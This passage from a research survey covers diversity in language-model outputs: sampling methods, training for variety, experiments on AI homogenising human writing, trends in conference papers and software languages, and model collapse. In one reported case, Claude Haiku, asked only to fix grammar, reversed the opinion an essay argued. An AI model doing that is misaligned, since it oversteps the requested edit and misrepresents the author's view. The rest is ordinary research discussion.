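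Jiang and colleagues concluded from their min-p test that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other samplers or prompts, and that the Hivemind study did not test any change to training. They also doubt that min-p increases variety, citing a reanalysis of human ratings collected by Nguyen and colleagues. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that the original analysis had left out a third of the scores, and that min-p had no advantage over ordinary samplers in quality or diversity. Schaeffer and one of the same colleagues also wrote this reanalysis, so it is not independent support, but the ratings came from min-p's own developers.

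The objections work against the claim that only training can help, but they are weaker against a more modest claim that Jiang and colleagues make in another version of their paper. There they call sampling methods "an important part of the solution" and say that training could preserve variety by default, without users having to do anything. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can reword prompts without involving users. But the company would then have to work out which requests call for variety, since an instruction to avoid the usual answer could make the answer to a factual question wrong.

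A model can therefore give answers other than its default, even when that default is strong, but people who specify nothing still receive the default. Someone who types "Write a metaphor about time" will probably get a comparison to a river, even if the poet prompt could have produced something else.

### Training for variety

The simplest change to training is to use more varied examples. As described earlier, this restored some of Olmo 3's variety, but later training stages removed it again.

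Varied examples can also make a model more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write sets of 1,000 mathematics problems, using a different kind of prompt for each set. They added solutions from a larger model, fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set, and tested the fine-tuned models on three benchmarks.

| Problems used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
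| None | 32.8% |
| One problem per request | 30.6% |
| Five per request | 34.3% |
| Five per request, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, with follow-up requests for more | 37.5% |

Models trained on problems from direct requests scored lower on average than models with no extra training. These scores show that more varied training data can improve accuracy, but the experiment did not measure whether the trained models' own answers became more varied.

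Developers can also train a model on human examples when they want its answers to vary as people's do. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 739 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and then had it play the person being persuaded. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling matched the fine-tuned model in reproducing the spread of human donations, without fine-tuning. But GPT-4.1's language was still more complex than people's, while the fine-tuned model's was closer to theirs.

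A more direct approach is to change what training rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues, as described earlier, got more varied answers by raising the rewards of good but unlikely ones. The formula for the trained model's probabilities shows the size of the bonus that would be needed. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes shares of 50, 30 and 20%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer with probability $p$ then needs a bonus of

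$$0.1 \times \log\frac{0.5}{p}$$

This is 0.05 for the second joke and 0.09 for the third, and all three jokes end up equally likely.

Such a bonus needs a quality threshold. Without one, it would also favour nonsense, because nonsense is very unlikely under the base model. If nonsense scored one point lower in quality than the jokes, each piece would be about 22,000 times less likely than a joke. But there are far more than 22,000 possible pieces of nonsense, so the model could still produce mostly nonsense.

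Other methods add a control for choosing the kind of answer a model gives. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with mode tokens, which are special input tokens meant to lead to different kinds of answer. A company could pick one of these tokens at random for each request, so that users would get variety without asking for it.

*PRISM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. If all of a model's attempts at a problem use the same method, the rewards only compare versions of one solution, and the model stops improving. PRISM reports that controlling how the model samples kept its attempts varied during training on mathematics and code, while a model that started from standard fine-tuning collapsed.

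Developers can check whether training has worked by comparing checkpoints, as described earlier, on prompts that were not used in training. They also need to repeat the measurement after each later stage, because that stage may undo the gain.

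## Tracing the effect on people's work and on later models

If many people build on a chatbot's default answers, their work may become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Much of the resulting text also ends up online, where developers gather training data for their next models.

### Experiments and before-and-after comparisons

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly choose who may use a model. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from access to the model, but the result holds only for that model, that task and those people. A before-and-after comparison uses real work, such as papers published before and after ChatGPT appeared. It can show that the work changed, but it rarely shows why, because so much else changed in the same years.

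Both kinds of study have to measure the group separately from its members. Suppose five people each plan a different event for a charity, and judges give every plan 5 out of 7. An assistant then suggests the same treasure hunt to all five, the judges give it a 6, and everyone adopts it. Every plan has improved, but the charity now has one idea to choose from instead of five, a loss nobody could notice by looking only at their own plan.

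### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same topic.

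The overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8% over writing alone, was statistically significant. Both models wrote roughly a third of the text, so the amount of help does not explain the difference. People's own sentences stayed as varied as before, and the extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers.

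Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, defined as how suitable a story was for its readers and for publication. Writers with low scores on a creativity test gained the most, and those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

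The stories also moved closer to their group's average. Embedding similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 points with up to five. These increases are small on that scale, but they equal 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among people writing alone. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so it is an unreliable basis for comparison.

Because each person wrote only one story, the experiment could not show whether individuals had also become more repetitive. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, collected 1,271 ideas from 36 people and analysed the answers of 33 of them. The tasks included thinking of ways to improve a toy and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Participants used ChatGPT for half of the tasks and a deck of cards with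 prompts such as "Turn it upside down" for the other half.

Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards, apparently because ChatGPT gave them similar ideas. Each person's own ideas were equally varied with either tool. Since everyone had a tool, the comparison does not show how either group would have done unaided, and the cards may have made ideas more varied than usual.

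### How large and how general the effect is

Two reviews that pooled such experiments differ on the size of the effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results from 1,017 participants and estimated that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but significant effect. The second estimate is probably more reliable because it includes more studies.

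The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. The review also found that some of the similarity persisted when people moved on to new tasks, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), though only a few studies tested this.

At least one large experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants thought of unusual uses for an object after seeing examples. Including AI ideas among the human examples made participants' own ideas more diverse but didn't change their average creativity. The results may differ because these participants saw AI ideas alongside human ones, while writers in the story experiment had only AI suggestions.

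Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether a second assistant helps. Their analysis covered 247 people, who each wrote two essays in about five minutes per essay. Some had no assistant, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some had both, with the two assistants given different jobs, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence. The average similarity between key points was 0.735 without help, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Essay quality rose by about as much with one assistant as with two.

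The difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so the benefit of adding a second assistant is uncertain. The design also cannot show whether any benefit came from using two models or from giving them different jobs. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points towards the different jobs, since it extends the story experiment with more varied AI ideas and attributes the original narrowing to uniform prompts.

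### Where in the process a person contributes

A person can also do one part of the work and leave the rest to a model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, split story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw the previous step's output and passed on their own. The researchers compared chains of six people with chains of six AI agents, then put a person in one role of otherwise all-AI chains.

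Readers rated the AI chains' stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35. But the stories that different AI chains wrote from the same prompt were more alike, with an average embedding distance of 0.19, compared with 0.53 for human chains. For example, two AI chains both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for a lost daughter.

People added the most variety when they wrote the plan or made the revisions. Human revision made the stories less creative, but stories planned by people were as creative as the all-AI stories and kept their added variety through the later AI steps. In an older experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories did not become significantly more alike in genre when people helped with ideas and outlining, though genre is a coarse measure that would not show whether two thrillers had the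 same plot.

The gap in diversity between human and AI chains probably overstates the difference in useful variety, because a draft that strays from its prompt counts as diverse until someone corrects it. One human draft strayed by describing a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned him into a machine gaining consciousness, which brought the story back to the prompt and raised its creativity rating from 3.75 to 5.75. The human chains did become less diverse over successive revisions. The AI agents also ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike.

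### Editing a finished draft

A model can also be asked only to improve a finished text, which already contains the writer's ideas. For *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rework 1,375 student essays with three prompts, without the students' involvement. GPT-5 then scored each version for overall quality and for features such as cohesion (how well the parts of the essay connect).

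| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Strengthen the argument | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality out of 6 (originally 2.69) | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.74 |
| Change in variance of cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Change in variance of argument depth | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Change in variance of number and use of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The table shortens the prompts. The second also asked for counterarguments. It made the essays differ more in the depth of their arguments, while the other two made them differ less.

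The drop in cohesion variance is weak evidence that the students' thinking became more alike, because two essays can both score 4 for cohesion and argue opposite things. With the simplest prompt, cohesion scores rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 for the least cohesive third of the essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most cohesive third. A teacher who helped every student connect their paragraphs would also reduce this variance.

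Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied changes in meaning using 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, along with expert comments and the students' own revisions. Three models then revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

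When asked to correct only the grammar of one essay, Claude Haiku changed a sentence saying that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks into one saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The common direction in which the embeddings moved may not always reflect a change of opinion like this one, because the models also replaced many pronouns in favor of a more formal style, which could move the embeddings too.

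The researchers also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to GPT-4o-mini. Heavy users wrote 68.9% more neutral essays than people without access. Those who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would have kept the benefit of random assignment.

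### Forty-four years of conference papers

If these effects were large in everyday use, they should show in published writing. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers they could obtain from the 1982 to 2026 editions of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. They compared the 2021 to 2023 editions with those of 2024 to 2026 because CHI 2024 was the first edition whose authors could have used widely available AI tools.

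Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths did not become more uniform. A measure of how long a text runs before it starts repeating words rose by 19%, the largest three-year change in the conference's history. However, these measures describe variety within each paper, and many papers could still share the same wide vocabulary.

A more direct test measures the share of four-word phrases that occur in at least two papers. In random sets of 25 papers from the same year, this share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41% for about a decade. It rose to between 0.42 and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025 and fell to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began too early for AI tools to have started it, and it ended when their use was probably highest. An earlier version of the count showed a false decline because many of the 2020 papers still contained the publisher's copyright notice.

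Papers changed in other ways. "Delve", a word that people associate with chatbots, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23. A classifier could usually identify whether a paper came from before or after 2024 using only the paper's function words. These results suggest that all the papers can shift in the same direction without getting closer to one another.

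Kosch and colleagues did not compare the papers' ideas, so their results do not contradict the experiments on stories and essays. The conference also nearly tripled in size, attracted new authors and shifted towards AI. Any of these changes could have made its papers more varied and so hidden some homogenisation.

Real-world studies of other activities do report a loss of diversity. Dolan describes a small but significant loss in the before-and-after studies in the 2026 review, which included published essays and visual art. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI analysis improved individual play while players converged on similar opening moves. Chess programs are not language models, so imitation of text cannot be the only cause of this pattern, which can also arise when everyone gets the same good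 advice.

### Languages in new software projects

The audits of coding models suggest that agents should push new projects towards Python and JavaScript. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 12,800 GitHub projects created after August 2025 for signs of coding agents, such as instruction files or changes that an agent had signed. At least 72% had such signs, compared with 26% of older projects. As a first check on whether agents favour Python and JavaScript, the table shows how common some languages were among projects with agent files.

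| Language | Older projects | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| JavaScript | 13.2% | 17.6% |
| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Go | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| C++ | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Python, JavaScript and TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript) all rose, as predicted. Rust's rise does not fit the prediction, because the audited models never chose it. Popularity in the training data also does not explain Java's fall, since the web has plenty of Java code and models solved about as many programming puzzles in Java as in Python.

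Robbes and colleagues suggest that Rust suits agents because its strict compiler gives them detailed feedback. The audits that found no Rust used models from 2022 to 2024 that wrote code without running it and so could not have benefited from that feedback. Developers may also choose Rust themselves now that they no longer have to write it by hand.

The comparison cannot separate these explanations from ordinary changes in fashion. Some of the older projects are more than ten years old, while the newer ones are often tools for AI agents, a field where certain programming languages are especially common. New projects also needed at least 100 saved changes and 5,000 lines of code within a few months to enter the sample, which favours projects that agents helped to build. Comparing projects with and without agents from the same months would be fairer, but agents often leave no trace, so many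 projects in the group without agents would in fact have used them.

The study counts languages but not libraries, so it does not test whether agents are spreading the packages they choose most often. Researchers could check this using the files that list each project's required libraries. If Claude Code influences its users' choices, for example, new projects built with it should use Zustand rather than Redux more often than similar projects built with other agents.

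### How a rare option disappears

People's work also becomes training data. Model collapse is the loss of rare content in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even if every model matches the frequencies in its training data perfectly, because a finite sample of a model's output can miss rare content by chance.

Suppose a collection has 100 texts about time and one of them uses an unusual metaphor. A model learns that share exactly and writes 100 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them contains the metaphor is

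$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If the metaphor is missing, no later model can learn it from this data. If it survives, its share may have gone up or down, and it could still disappear in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten. In rare cases it spreads by luck, so its average share across many repetitions of the experiment would stay at 1%.

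Exaggeration speeds up the loss and makes it predictable. If each model writes at a temperature of 0.5, the shares of the three metaphors from the beginning go from 70, 20 and 10% to 91, 7 and 2% after one generation, and to 99.3, 0.7 and 0.04% after two. Here the shares of the rarer metaphors shrink however many texts each model writes.

Keeping the original texts changes the result. If every new model trains on the original 100 texts plus all the generated ones, the unusual metaphor can never vanish from the data. The first generated batch makes up half of the collection, the second a third and the third a quarter, so each new batch moves the metaphor's share less. The variance that the batches add to its share is at most

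$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\cdots\right) \approx 0.64\,\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

where $p$ is the original share and $N$ is the number of texts per batch. When each batch replaces the last, every generation adds nearly the full $p(1-p)/N$ at first, and the drift continues until one option has taken over. Keeping the originals does not protect content that was missing from them, and the metaphor's share can still fall well below 1%.

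### The debate over model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare content and later produced repetitive nonsense. One text that began with medieval architecture ended with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

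Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers add generated text to their existing data rather than replacing it. In a simple statistical model, they showed that error grows with every generation if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error if the data accumulate. The limit comes from the same kind of sum as in the metaphor example. Accumulating data also prevented the collapse in their experiments with small models of text, images and molecules.

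Generated data may still do harm when a model's error is bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even one generated example per thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their proof covers simplified models and unfiltered generated data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. This is compatible with the bound, since the error can stay below it while extra data no longer reduce the error.

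In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They argued that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers avoid, such as discarding all the real data. This is a strong objection to forecasts that models will end up producing nonsense, but a weaker one to the concern that they will gradually lose rare content, since that loss might not show up in a model's average error.

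By 2026, developers such as the K2 Team were deliberately mixing generated text into their training data, and useful models can come from such a mixture. Developers choose and filter that text, but the generated text they collect from web pages often has no label. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews for a major 2026 AI conference as AI-generated, even though the conference prohibited such reviews.

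Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting the loss of rare content, because they mostly reward correct answers, and a model that no longer produces unusual metaphors or uses obscure libraries can still answer correctly. Researchers could test for the loss directly by training several generations of an open model on known mixtures of human and generated text, then counting how often selected rare items appear in each generation's output. They would also have to vary how the generated text was filtered, since a filter that keeps only the best-rated answers could remove rare items even when all the original data remain.
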